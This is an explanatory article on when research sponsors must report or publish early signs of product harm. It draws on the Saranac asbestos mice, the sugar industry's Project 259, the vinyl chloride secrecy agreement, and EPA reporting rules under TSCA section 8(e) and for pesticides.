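# Preliminary adverse findings in sponsor-funded research: duties to report and to publish

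## What a preliminary adverse finding is, and who may need to be told

A preliminary adverse finding is an early sign that a product may cause harm, from a study that is unfinished, small, unreplicated or not yet fully analysed. It might be a run of liver injuries halfway through a drug trial, or a survey in which heavy users of an app report feeling worse than light users do. The sponsor, the party that pays for the research and gains or loses by its result, is often the first to learn of it. A sponsor may hire a university or use its own staff. Such funding is common. Industry supplied 57 to 61 percent of the money for biomedical research in the United States from 1995 to 2003, according to the National Academies' *Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2009).

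The sponsor holds information that other people could use to protect themselves, but sharing it may reduce the sponsor's sales, and the information may be wrong. Makers of asbestos, sugar, chemicals, medicines and social media have faced this problem, and AI developers now face it when they test their own models for dangerous abilities.

### How a finding can be unconfirmed

One study can have several of these weaknesses at once.

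- **Interim data.** The study is still running, and a difference between groups may grow or vanish by the planned end. In a trial of the arthritis drug celecoxib that the National Academies describe, the drug had an advantage at six months and none at twelve. There the early figures flattered the product. Early signs of harm can fade in the same way.
- **Small sample.** When there are only a handful of cases, luck can put most of them in one group.
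- **No control group.** Without similar people who did not use the product, researchers cannot tell how many users would have fallen ill anyway.
- **Unreplicated result.** Only one team has seen the effect, and a fault in that team's method could have produced it.
- **Incomplete analysis.** Nobody has yet removed duplicate cases, looked for other causes or checked whether larger doses do more harm.

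European drug regulators have terms for the stages between a suspicion and an established risk. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a "signal" as information that suggests a new, possibly causal link between a medicine and an event, and that is likely enough to be worth checking. To validate a signal, reviewers consider how many separate cases there are, whether the timing fits, whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped the drug, and whether a biological mechanism is plausible. If the evidence justifies more analysis, the signal is validated. It becomes "confirmed" when the responsible regulator decides that the EU's drug safety committee should investigate it.

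A confirmed signal in this sense is still a preliminary adverse finding, because the European Medicines Agency states that confirmation does not imply an established causal relationship. A "refuted" signal is also provisional, since it means only that reviewers could not establish a causal link at that point in time. Regulators therefore begin examining a finding when the evidence is still well short of proof, and a follow-up study to confirm or refute it may come much later.

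### Four recipients, four different acts

People who argue about whether a company "disclosed" a finding may have any of four acts in mind.

**Telling the people at risk** lets them protect themselves. A trial participant can withdraw, and a worker can ask for a mask. They need to know what to do, and few of them can judge the quality of the evidence.

**Telling a regulator in confidence** lets it compare the finding with information the sponsor lacks. A safety signal often concerns every medicine with the same active substance, as the European Medicines Agency notes, so reports about a rival's product may settle the matter. A reporting duty requires telling a particular recipient, such as a regulator, but not necessarily the public, so a company can comply fully without its customers learning of the finding.

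**Telling other researchers**, at a meeting or by sharing data, reaches the people best able to find a mistake or repeat the work. A preprint, a manuscript posted online before peer review, is a borderline case because it is meant for colleagues but anyone can read it.

**Publishing** puts the methods and results on the public record. It usually takes longest, because the authors must finish the analysis and reviewers must examine it.

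Researchers may fear that giving an early warning will prevent them from publishing the full paper later, but the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has largely removed the grounds for that fear. Many journals forbid authors to disclose the contents of an accepted but unpublished paper to the media, government agencies or manufacturers. Under the ICMJE's *Overlapping Publications*, however, disclosure may be justified when the paper describes a public health hazard, such as a serious adverse effect of a drug. This "should not jeopardize publication", though the author should agree it with the editor beforehand where possible. Journals may also consider a full paper after a preprint, a letter or a conference abstract. David Resnik lists testimony to government committees among the exceptions to the journal rule against prior release.

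The ICMJE editors are much more cautious about going straight to the public. Their *Journals and the Media* warns that news reports of unreviewed research can spread premature conclusions, and says that very little medical research is urgent enough to release before full publication. When research is that urgent, the editors want public health authorities to decide whether to release it early and to take responsibility for that decision. On this view, a worried researcher should go to the authority first, which works only if the authority is willing to act.

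### Researcher, institution and sponsor

The researcher's duties are the most explicit. The current Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's (WMA's) statement of ethical principles for research on human participants, requires researchers to monitor risks continuously (WMA, 2024). If the risks turn out to outweigh the potential benefits, researchers must assess whether to continue, change or stop the study. Where a study requires monitoring, they must also give information, especially about serious adverse events, to the ethics committee or a safety monitoring body.

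The institution, typically a university or hospital, controls the conditions under which the researcher works. It commonly signs the contract with the sponsor. The contract's publication clause determines who may publish, after what review and with whose consent. The American Medical Association (AMA, 2022) says in its guidance on conflicts of interest that physicians who lead research institutions and funding bodies should promote guidelines that make investigators' responsibilities clear. The WMA holds that ethics committees must be able to resist undue influence from a sponsor and to suspend ongoing research.

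The sponsor may be the only party that can see a pattern across all of a trial's sites. If a trial runs at forty hospitals and each has one unexplained death, no single investigator has much to report. The National Academies found that investigators in some industry-supported research lacked full access to the data and relied almost entirely on company statisticians. In January 2026 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added to its recommendations that all authors should be able to review the supporting data, and that contracts for sponsored research should expressly provide for that access (ICMJE, 2026).

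Sponsors also have to judge for themselves how serious a problem is. In Europe, an "emerging safety issue" is one that the company holding a medicine's licence considers to need regulators' urgent attention. Unfinished data can be enough, since one example in the European Medicines Agency guideline is an unexpectedly high rate of fatal or life-threatening events in a study that is still running.

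When the sponsor employs the researchers, no separate institution stands between them. An employee who sees a warning sign has a professional duty to raise it, but their manager may prefer to wait. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose code covers many such employees at software companies, sets a low threshold for reporting. It obliges computing professionals to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and it accepts that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do nothing. It also warns that careless reporting can do harm.

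### False alarms and late warnings

After a false alarm, patients may give up a useful medicine, the maker loses sales, and people may pay less attention to the next warning. A late warning leaves people exposed to a real hazard that someone already had reason to suspect. The National Academies list several apparent cases of late warning. The maker of an implantable defibrillator allegedly failed to report potentially fatal design defects for more than three years. In a trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, patients who received the product had more deaths and heart attacks, and the results went unreleased for five years after the sponsor stopped the trial.

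Waiting for better evidence reduces false alarms and makes late warnings more likely. An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh the two. Suppose that, before any testing, a product has a 5% chance of carrying a certain hazard. A test detects 80% of real hazards, and it also gives a positive result for 10% of harmless products. Among 1,000 such products, the expected results are:

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
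|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard is real | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No hazard | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 products that test positive, 40 are hazardous, so a positive result means about a 30% chance that the hazard is real. The figure is low because harmless products outnumber hazardous ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate produces many false positives. It is still about six times the 5% chance before the test.

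Whether to report depends on what each error costs. Let *H* be the harm that a report would avert if the hazard is real, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Reporting pays on average when

(40/135) × *H* > (95/135) × *C*,

which simplifies to *H* > (95/40) × *C*. The harm averted must exceed about 2.4 times the cost of a false alarm. *H* includes only the harm that a report now would prevent and a report after the follow-up study would not. If that study takes two weeks, *H* may be small; if it takes two years, *H* may be very large.

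The same result can justify one kind of report and not another, because *H*, the harm a correct report averts, and *C*, the damage a mistaken one does, vary with the recipient. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the hazard is real. A correct confidential notice would avert 40 units of harm, and a mistaken one would do 5 units of damage, mostly in wasted staff time. The ratio of *H* to *C* is 8, and the notice is justified if the chance of a real hazard exceeds 11% (5/45), so it should be sent. A public announcement would reach more people and avert 100 units of harm if correct, but it would do 60 units of damage if mistaken. Its ratio is about 1.7, and it is justified only if the chance exceeds 37.5% (60/160), so it should wait.

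Now suppose a follow-up test of the same accuracy is also positive. On average, 32 of the 40 hazardous products would test positive again, as would 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones. The chance that the hazard is real rises to 32/41.5, or about 77%, and the announcement is justified. This assumes that the two tests err independently. If both used the same faulty instrument, the second result would raise that chance much less.

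A confidential notice is not sufficient in every case. If an announcement would prevent 300 units of harm, its ratio is 5 and the company should make it after the first test. If the regulator is slow and a notice would prevent only 10 units, the same calculation does not justify the notice.

Who does the calculation also matters. Suppose the sponsor would bear the whole cost of a mistaken notice but only a quarter of the harm to users. Even if everyone in the company were honest, it would count 10 units of harm against 5 of cost, find a ratio of 2, and not report a finding that was worth reporting.

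Some evidence suggests that late warnings are the more likely error in sponsored research. *Sponsorship bias in clinical trials* (Jefferson, 2020) defines sponsorship bias as the distortion of a trial's design and reporting to favour the sponsor's aims. One review that the National Academies cite found that industry-funded studies were more likely than others to conclude that a drug was safe, even among studies with a statistically significant increase in adverse events. Another covered 49 meta-analyses of blood pressure treatments by people with financial ties to a single drug company. Of these, 27 had favourable results, but 45 had favourable conclusions. The National Academies found little direct evidence of deliberate skewing, but found multiple cases in which sponsors had withheld important results.

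### What the professional codes leave open

The professional codes agree that researchers should report unwelcome results. *Principles for Disseminating Research Results*, opinion 7.2.1 of the American Medical Association's ethics code, states that physicians should report results accurately, "including subsequent negative findings", and should not intentionally withhold information for personal gain. The World Medical Association (WMA) goes further. It requires researchers to make the results of research on human participants publicly available, whether positive, negative or inconclusive, and it also places obligations on sponsors, editors and publishers. The ISMPP, a society of medical publication professionals, expects its members to ensure timely publication of all study results, whatever the outcome.

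These norms fit a finished study better than an early sign of harm. A "negative" result usually means that a treatment did not work, not that it injures people. "Inconclusive" results would include a small completed study with an unclear outcome, but the WMA text has no rule on publishing interim findings. It says participants should have the option of learning a study's general outcome and results, which does not clearly cover a worrying pattern halfway through. The AMA's ban on withholding for personal gain might not cover a scientist who stays silent to spare an employer a loss.

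The AMA wants dissemination to be "timely" and information for the media to be "prompt", but it also wants physicians to remain committed to peer review, which takes time. It allows researchers to withhold findings that others could misuse, though only in rare circumstances and only as far as protection against misuse reasonably requires. *DoH2013 vs DoH2024* (Reiter, 2024), a comparison of the old and new texts, shows that the WMA made researchers accountable for the "timeliness" of their reports only in 2024. Neither body gives a number of days or says whether to count from the first suspicious case, the end of the analysis or the end of the study. Legislators and regulators have set triggers and deadlines for some fields, including chemical manufacture and clinical trials. Where no such rule applies, a researcher who writes to a regulator within a week and one who waits eighteen months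 for a second study can both claim to have been timely.

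## 1936 to 1974: early results that sponsors kept back

Until the 1970s, few rules governed what a manufacturer had to do when its own research showed an early sign of harm, so its response usually depended on the contract and the budget. Makers of asbestos, sugar and vinyl chloride all paid for animal experiments that produced a preliminary adverse finding. The asbestos companies cut theirs from a report, the sugar industry's research foundation stopped funding the study, and the chemical companies agreed among themselves to keep theirs secret.

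### Asbestos: eleven mice at Saranac Lake

In 1936 Vandiver Brown, general counsel of the asbestos company Johns-Manville, persuaded a group of manufacturers to pay for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. The laboratory's director, the pathologist LeRoy Gardner, would expose animals to asbestos dust to learn how it caused asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The work would take about three years and cost $5,000 a year. Nine companies signed the agreement. Much of the correspondence about the experiments appears in the Illinois Appellate Court's opinion in *Rodarmel v. Pneumo Abex, L.L.C.* (2011), a lawsuit over asbestos exposure.

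Brown wrote that the results would belong to the companies, which would decide "whether, to what extent and in what manner" to make them public. If they chose to publish, Gardner would first submit the manuscript for their approval. Gardner accepted three days later, giving the sponsors full editorial control before the experiments had produced any results. None of the five questions Brown wanted answered was about cancer.

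In February 1943 Gardner sent Brown an outline of a planned monograph. He wrote that 8 of 11 mice that had inhaled long-fibre asbestos for 15 to 24 months had developed malignant lung tumours, and he gave the rate as 81.8%. Eight of 11 is 72.7%. He probably based the higher figure on 9 of the 11 mice, the number he had counted with tumours of some kind, according to handwritten notes that Schepers, a later director of the laboratory, printed in *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (1995). Among 143 mice that had inhaled other dusts for 23 to 31 months, the average rate was 18.8%.

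Gardner himself listed the experiment's weaknesses. He had not designed it to study cancer. The mice exposed to asbestos came from a different strain from many of the comparison mice, and their strain was apparently unusually prone to tumours. He had no unexposed mice of the same strain and age. Too few animals had survived beyond 15 months. Guinea pigs, rabbits, rats, cats and dogs had shown no increase in lung tumours after two to three years of exposure to the dust.

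Luck is a poor explanation for so large a difference. If the true background rate was 18.8%, 8 or more of 11 mice would develop tumours in only about one experiment in 6,700. The strain of mouse explains the result much better, because if half of all mice of that strain develop lung tumours without any asbestos, the same result would occur in about one experiment in nine. Gardner did not know the strain's background rate, so he could not tell which calculation applied. Tumours also developed in 3 of 22 mice that had inhaled short-fibre asbestos, which he considered practically inert. That was about seven times the rate in mice that had inhaled other dusts for a similar period. Either short fibres also caused cancer, or the strain was at least partly responsible.

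Schepers later disputed the epidemiologist Philip Enterline's suggestion that Gardner had seen only adenomas, which are benign. Gardner's notes describe one mouse with a large carcinoma that had spread to the liver and spleen, and another with tumour masses throughout the abdomen. But he also classified several of the tumours as adenomas, so "8 malignant" was probably too strong.

Gardner called the evidence "suggestive but not conclusive". He also told Brown that the question of cancer now seemed more significant than he had imagined, and he knew of ten reported lung cancers in people with asbestosis. He nevertheless advised leaving cancer out of the report because he first wanted to do a proper repeat, which would take two or three years. The proposal to omit the tumours therefore came from the researcher, who meant it as a postponement.

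In March 1943 Gardner asked the National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, to fund the repeat study. He did not find the money. Schepers says that the manufacturers refused further involvement once Gardner had raised the subject of cancer. Gardner died in 1946, and three years later the cancer study was still only a draft plan.

The laboratory completed a report on his experiments in September 1948, and Brown sent it to the sponsors. One sponsor, Keasbey & Mattison, replied in a confidential letter, *Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments* (1948), that the tumour results were "inconclusive" and that the whole paragraph headed "Neoplasm" should be deleted. Most of the sponsors then met and voted to delete the references to cancer and tumours, according to Legal Newsline's *Ill. court reverses $17.8M asbestos verdict*. The version the laboratory published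 in 1951 did not mention cancer or tumours.

The case for waiting to publish was weaker by 1948 than in 1943. According to Schepers, Britain's chief inspector of factories had reported in 1947 that 13.2% of people with asbestosis developed lung or pleural cancer, against 1.32% of people with silicosis, a similar disease caused by silica dust. The laboratory had also sent Gardner's manuscript to Kenneth Lynch, a pathologist who had published one of the first American reports of cancer in an asbestos worker. Lynch recommended publishing it unchanged.

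A follow-up study with the controls that Gardner's experiment lacked finally began in 1951, sponsored by the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association. Schepers reports that 179 mice inhaled chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos, while 181 did not. After 14 months, 9.5% of the exposed mice had lung tumours, against 5.5% of the controls, or about 17 mice against 10. That difference could easily arise by chance. By the end of the study the difference had grown, and the exposed mice had 5.7 times the controls' rate.

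Nobody published the result. Arthur Vorwald, who had run the study, left the laboratory and took the slides with him. Schepers, his successor, sent the sponsor the statistics and urged Vorwald to publish now that the contract no longer bound him, but Vorwald died in 1976 without doing so. This account calls for caution because Schepers wrote it four decades later, partly to defend Gardner's reputation, and never managed to check what kinds of tumours the mice had. If it is accurate, the result remained unpublished even after the sponsors' original objection no longer applied.

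The secrecy also kept information from people inside the industry. On a visit to Saranac in 1949, before he became director, Schepers found a file on 11 cancers among Quebec asbestos workers. The mining association's lawyer had given the cases to Gardner in confidence. Schepers mentioned them to the medical directors of two asbestos companies' clinics in Quebec, who were astonished. The directors knew of six other lung cancers among some 6,000 current employees, so they had seen only about a third of the known cases when they concluded that their asbestos did not cause cancer.

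Johns-Manville told users of asbestos about cancer much later. In October 1968 the company told Bendix, a maker of brake linings, that its bags of asbestos would carry a label stating that inhaling the dust over long periods "may be harmful". A paper that followed in January 1969, almost 26 years after Gardner's outline, named lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen.

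### Sugar: Project 259

In some experiments sugar and starch had different effects on fats in the blood. In the mid-1960s John Hickson, who managed research for the Sugar Research Foundation, an American industry body, suspected that gut bacteria might be the reason. The foundation, which became the International Sugar Research Foundation in July 1968, paid W.F.R. Pover of the University of Birmingham in England to find out. Pover's main experiment used germ-free rats, which laboratories raise in sealed isolators so that they carry no bacteria.

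*Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) reconstructs the project from the foundation's internal reports. Pover received US$29,304 for the 27 months from June 1968 to September 1970. The article mentions no publication clause, and the foundation may not have needed one.

Pover's first notable result came from a preliminary study of the enzyme beta-glucuronidase. Other researchers had already associated high levels of the enzyme in urine with bladder cancer. Pover found that rats on a basic diet high in starch had more of a substance that inhibits the enzyme in their urine than rats on a high-sugar diet. In its 1969 report, the foundation described this as one of the first demonstrations of a biological difference between rats fed sugar and rats fed starch.

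The main experiment produced a result in August 1970. Germ-free rats on a high-sugar diet had sharply lower triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, than rats on the basic diet, and the two groups' levels did not overlap. Pover next planned to give the same germ-free rats bacteria while keeping them on sugar, for which he needed about 18 weeks. If their triglycerides then rose, he would have shown that bacteria were responsible, at least in rats.

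Neither result came close to showing that sugar harmed people. The enzyme study concerned an inhibitor in urine, and the connection with bladder cancer came from other researchers' work. The basic diet contained soybean, fish and yeast as well as cereals, so the two groups' diets differed in more than starch. In the germ-free experiment, Pover had not yet fed any rats the starch diet or carried out the step with bacteria.

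On September 10, 1970, Hickson reported to sugar executives on how much useful information each of the foundation's projects had produced. For Project 259 he put the value at "nil". The foundation did not approve the 12 more weeks of funding Pover needed, which would have cost about $3,000 at the project's average rate of spending.

The follow-up study never appeared. Pover hoped to find other support, but Kearns and colleagues could not identify any published results from the project.

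They infer that the foundation expected an unwelcome answer and thought ending the grant would prevent it. The foundation's representatives had visited the laboratory in 1969, apparently without objecting to the quality of the work, and they knew that Pover had no new funder. An internal report of 1974 also accepted that rats with normal bacteria had higher triglycerides on sugar, and suggested that bacteria fermenting the sugar were the cause.

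Kearns and colleagues also argue that publication would probably have led regulators to examine sugar as a possible carcinogen. In October 1969 the US Food and Drug Administration had withdrawn cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners, from its list of substances recognised as safe, because rats fed large amounts had developed bladder tumours. This part of the argument is weaker because Pover had reported a difference in an enzyme inhibitor, not tumours.

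The article acknowledges that little information survives about the study's design and that it cannot explain why the results were never published. Pover may have failed to find money in time, or he may have finished the work and found that it was unpublishable.

The Sugar Association, the industry's American trade group, replied in November 2017 that the article was speculation about events nearly five decades old. It said the study had ended because it was late and over budget, and that the foundation was reorganising at the time. It added that the British Nutrition Foundation had been expected to continue the funding but had not done so, for reasons the association did not know.

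Part of that reply fits the evidence in the article. Equipment had arrived late, and a year into the project Pover had done only preliminary work. The foundation was reorganising, and a plan for British funding would explain why Pover hoped for support from elsewhere. The reply does not explain why a sponsor that wanted the result would stop 12 weeks before getting it. But sponsors do abandon late projects for ordinary reasons, and a rating of "nil" could mean that Hickson feared the result or that he had lost patience.

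### Ending a study early

A sponsor can stop a study by declining to renew the grant, whereas deleting a paragraph requires a request that may survive in a file. A contract that guarantees the researcher's right to publish gives little protection in that case, because there is no manuscript to censor. Pover had only part of an experiment, which few journals would have accepted.

Stopping can also distort the evidence across many studies. Suppose a sponsor pays for ten studies of a harmful product and checks each one's results halfway through. It ends the seven that look bad and lets the three that look harmless finish. Every number in the three published papers may be correct, yet readers will think the product is safer than it is because they cannot know about the other seven.

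There are good reasons to end a study early, such as injuries to participants or runaway costs. An outsider judging a case would want to know whether the decision-makers had seen interim results, how much it would have cost to finish, and what reason they gave at the time. The foundation had Pover's August report, and the remaining cost was small. Hickson's "nil" is the closest thing to a reason from the time, and it is too short to settle much. If the foundation and Pover had agreed in writing, before the first results, on what would justify stopping, there would be less to argue about. The same information matters in judging later cases, such as Meta's halted experiment on leaving Facebook.

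### Vinyl chloride: a promise of secrecy

Manufacturers make the plastic PVC from a gas called vinyl chloride. In 1970 Pier Luigi Viola, a doctor who worked for the chemical company Solvay, reported tumours in rats that had breathed the gas at 30,000 parts per million (ppm). The American workplace limit was 500 ppm, so companies could reply that no worker breathed nearly as much as Viola's rats. The Italian manufacturer Montedison and several other European companies paid Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna, to test lower concentrations.

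By late 1972 Maltoni had found tumours in rats at 250 ppm, half the American limit. Some were angiosarcomas of the liver, a very rare cancer of the blood vessels.

Maltoni's experiments were still running and unpublished, and it was uncertain whether people would react as rats did. But the evidence was much better than Gardner's, because Maltoni had unexposed control animals and several dose levels, and Viola had already found that the same gas caused tumours.

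American manufacturers learned of the results through their trade association, the Manufacturing Chemists' Association. In October 1972 they agreed to keep the European data confidential in exchange for access to it. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that recommends workplace limits, had asked for information on vinyl chloride, and the association's representatives met NIOSH officials in July 1973. Drawing on the association's internal papers, the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner conclude in *Deceit and Denial* (2002) that the representatives withheld Maltoni's finding of liver cancer at 250 ppm.

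The companies had chosen to accept terms that ruled out even a confidential notice to a regulator, although they could answer that they had given the Europeans their word. Because of the agreement, NIOSH had to consider the gas without the results of the most relevant experiment anyone had done.

In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich announced that three workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, the cancer that Maltoni had seen in his rats. The disease is so rare that three cases in one plant could hardly be a coincidence, so the deaths confirmed his finding in humans. His results soon became public, and he continued the experiments. American regulators adopted a new limit of 1 ppm before the end of the year.

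Because of the secrecy agreement, employees breathed the gas for another 15 months without a warning. In that time, employers could have reduced exposure and doctors could have examined workers' livers. This cancer usually takes many years to develop, so the agreement did not cause the three deaths.

### What internal documents can show about motive

Company papers are good evidence of what a sponsor knew and when, but less reliable evidence of why it acted. The asbestos companies took control of publication more than six years before Gardner reported any tumours, so their contract does not prove that they meant to hide evidence of cancer. The Illinois Appellate Court did find evidence that Brown hoped for data that would favour the industry and stand up in court. Keasbey & Mattison's stated reason for the 1948 deletion was one that Gardner himself had given.

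A stated reason is more convincing if the company also applied it to welcome results. Keasbey & Mattison's letter partly fails this test. One of the points the company considered most significant was a theory that asbestosis "seems more likely" to result from mechanical irritation. This theory was also tentative, but the company did not ask for its removal. The company also singled out a passage reporting that tuberculosis in the dusted animals had usually stopped spreading and healed. *Asbestos*, an article in the radical magazine Science for the People, claims that NIOSH later found the Saranac animal work too poor to use in setting an asbestos standard, while the industry went on citing it to its own credit.

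Judges have read the Saranac papers in opposite ways. A 2008 opinion in *Dukes v. Pneumo Abex* said the companies had forced the laboratory to remove the references to cancer. The Illinois Appellate Court overruled that decision in 2011, holding that there was evidence that each of the two defendants had concealed the dangers of asbestos on its own initiative, but none that they had agreed with other companies to do so. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court reversed a ruling that had allowed a similar conspiracy claim to continue, as Product Law Perspective's *Illinois Supreme Court Cites Established Precedent in Rejecting Asbestos Civil Conspiracy Claims* (2020) reports.

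These decisions concerned conspiracy, which requires an agreement, and did not establish that the sponsors were right to cut the tumour findings. The judge who wrote the 2011 opinion came close to saying so, however. Legal Newsline's *Appellate judges take sting out of Illinois opinion* quotes him as writing, "It cannot be unlawful to hide information that is devoid of significance." But Gardner had told the sponsors that the mouse results, though insufficient proof, justified two or three years of further work.

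Some historians go further than the courts. Lilienfeld (1991), in *The silence*, concludes that the asbestos industry and many of its insurers systematically developed and then suppressed information about cancer. The Saranac letters support the claim of suppression better than the claim of systematic development, because the researchers found the tumours by accident while studying something else.

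All such histories depend on which documents survive. Lawyers for injured people obtained many of the asbestos documents, and Schepers held Gardner's notes under a court order. Kearns and colleagues found the sugar foundation's reports in a university archive, among the papers of the chemist Roger Adams. These documents survived partly by luck. Egilman and colleagues (2014), in *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law*, note that the companies numbered the copies of one report and routinely asked for drafts back. If a sponsor recovered every copy and was never sued, historians would have no documents to study.

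Some cases are more likely to be lost than others. A company that reported a worrying result to the regulator and changed its product would have left little for a lawyer or historian to look for, and so would a company that hid a warning that turned out to be false. If sponsors had concealed all 135 positive tests in the earlier invented example, later generations would probably have heard only about the 40 real hazards, and would have concluded that concealed warnings are nearly always right.

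Project 259 is unusual because it came to light without a lawsuit or a death count. Nobody knows whether the risk suggested by its results is real. In 2017, 47 years after the funding ended, Kearns and colleagues were still calling for research on diet, beta-glucuronidase and bladder cancer.

Scandals therefore cannot show how often sponsors hold back early results, or how many of those results would have been confirmed. Answering those questions requires collecting ordinary cases, including false alarms, as they occur. A legal duty to report creates such a collection, even when its purpose is only to warn the regulator. Congress imposed this duty on chemical makers in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976.

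## 1976 onward: the duty of chemical makers to report unconfirmed evidence

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act took effect on January 1, 1977. It requires a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical in the United States to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The statute exempts only a company that actually knows EPA already has adequate information.

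Congress did not say how much evidence is reasonable or how fast "immediately" is. EPA published its interpretation in 1978, and the current version is *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003). Unlike the duty to report, the guidance is not binding, but EPA considers it when enforcing the law.

### Who must report, and when a company "knows"

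The law has no exemption for small businesses, small volumes or chemicals made only for research. In *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, its questions and answers for companies, EPA explains that contract laboratories and consultants have no duty to report unless they also deal in chemicals. Their clients must report instead. Had the law existed in 1943, the decision about the Saranac mice would have fallen to Johns-Manville, which received Gardner's outline, and not to Gardner. People with no duty to report can send EPA a voluntary notice, but few do. EPA received an average of five a year from 2022 to 2024, according to the *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request* it wrote to renew its permission to collect the notices.

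A company obtains information as soon as any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it does. If a company toxicologist sees tumours on Monday, the company's time to report starts that day, even if no manager hears of them for a month.

That toxicologist also has a personal duty to report. EPA allows employees to fulfil this duty by telling the company, if the company has set up and publicised a procedure for handling such reports. The company must tell employees what to report and to whom, and warn them of the federal penalties for failing to report. It must also tell them promptly in writing whether it sent the information to EPA and, if it did not, that they have a legally protected right to go to the agency themselves. Without such a procedure, employees remain responsible until EPA has the information. The officers in charge of reporting are personally liable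 whether or not the company has a procedure.

These rules help an employee whose manager would rather wait to report. The manager can still decide against reporting, but must give that decision in writing to the employee, who is the person most likely to disagree with it.

Companies do not have to search for information they lack, but EPA treats a company as knowing whatever a prudent person in its position would know, so deliberately not reading a report is no defence. The agency also lists no exemption for results received under a promise of secrecy, such as the one American vinyl chloride makers gave in 1972.

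### How much evidence is enough

EPA tells companies not to wait for conclusive evidence. The evidence may leave the size of the risk uncertain, but it should "reliably ascribe the effect to the chemical". Preliminary results from an unfinished controlled study can meet this standard. *Reporting Requirements*, an older EPA page, states that the information "need not be complete or definitive" and that range-finding studies, preliminary results and draft reports may be sufficient.

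A range-finding study is a short test at several doses that researchers use to choose the doses for a larger study. Companies run these tests routinely and expect some poisoning at the top doses. In its questions and answers, EPA asks companies to consider reporting one if it shows a previously unknown effect or harm at lower doses than previously reported.

In long cancer studies, researchers often kill and examine some of the animals partway through. If the exposed animals already have significantly more benign tumours than the controls, the company should report that result, because benign tumours may become malignant. Enterline suggested that Gardner had seen only benign adenomas, but under this rule that would not have excused a failure to report them.

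Evidence from outside the laboratory usually has to form a pattern, such as similar illnesses among people who handled the same chemical. A single human cancer or death can be enough if it strongly implicates one chemical or a few. Weak pieces of evidence can also be enough when combined. EPA's example is dizziness in a group of exposed workers, together with early experiments in which the same chemical disturbed the nervous system.

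Under section 8(e), companies may not leave out an animal result because they doubt that it applies to people. When deciding whether to report, they also may not consider the chemical's economic benefits or the cost of restricting it. Counting such costs led the sponsor in the earlier calculation to report too little.

The standard still leaves room for dispute. Because Gardner's mouse experiment lacked proper controls, a company lawyer could have argued that it did not reliably ascribe the tumours to asbestos. The better reading is that the result was reportable, because EPA wants such evidence before a conclusive study has been done.

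Whether a risk is substantial also depends on how serious the effect is and how likely people are to suffer it. For cancer, birth defects, mutations, death and serious or prolonged incapacitation, EPA presumes exposure simply because the chemical is in commerce. For lesser effects, the duty to report applies only if the company also has reason to expect significant exposure.

For acute poisoning, the weight EPA gives to exposure depends on the dose that kills half the test animals, measured in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If the oral dose is below 50, EPA considers the result reportable regardless of exposure. Between 50 and 500, the decision depends on exposure, and above 500 the result is not reportable.

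Companies do not have to send EPA information that they obtained entirely from scientific publications or the news. They may also leave out results that only confirm a well-established effect at a similar dose in a similar animal.

### From 15 working days to 30 calendar days

Under the 1978 policy, "immediately" meant within 15 working days. In 2003 EPA changed this to 30 calendar days, which gave companies roughly nine more days. They had asked for more time to prepare notices, and EPA judged from experience that the delay would not hamper its response. Thirty days also matched the usual minimum under federal paperwork rules, although EPA acknowledged that the statute would have justified a shorter deadline.

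The reporting period starts on the day the company obtains the information, even if the study or analysis is unfinished. A company with suspicious interim results in March therefore cannot wait for a final report in December. It should report emergencies, such as a dangerous spill, by telephone at once. It may report widespread contamination that is not an emergency through another federal scheme with a deadline of up to 90 days.

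A company that obtains new information after filing a notice must report it within 30 days. Without this rule, it could send a vague early warning and then withhold worse results. But EPA asks for supplementary information only "if appropriate", which does not clearly cover a follow-up study that finds the chemical harmless. EPA's files may therefore contain warnings contradicted by later studies that the agency never received.

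### Pesticides: unfinished and abandoned studies

Pesticides come under a separate statute, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act. A company that registers a pesticide must send EPA any further factual information about the pesticide's unreasonable adverse effects. *Reporting Requirements for Risk/Benefit Information* (eCFR, 40 CFR Part 159) sets out the detailed rules, which are binding, unlike the section 8(e) guidance.

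The usual deadline is again 30 calendar days. The company is considered to know whatever an outside agent learns while acting for it, so a discovery at a contract laboratory can start the 30 days. For toxicity studies, the company must report harm that, compared with earlier submissions, appears in a different organ, at a lower dose, after a shorter exposure, more often, in a different kind of animal or through a different route of exposure.

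Part 159 is also much more precise about unfinished studies. It requires a company to report one in any of these situations:

- **A study with up to 90 days of testing.** The testing is over and someone has done a preliminary analysis. The company may take a reasonable time to complete the final analysis, but no more than 90 days. After that it must report what it has.
- **A study with more than 90 days of testing.** The same rule applies, but the company has up to a year to complete the analysis.
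- **Serious harm in a study of any length.** The company must report even if testing is still under way, once it has had the information for 30 days. It must be reasonable to attribute the harm to the pesticide, for example because the control animals did not suffer it or because it is unusual for that kind of animal.

The company therefore has time to analyse an ordinary adverse result properly, but not a serious one. It also must not withhold reportable information until a journal publishes it.

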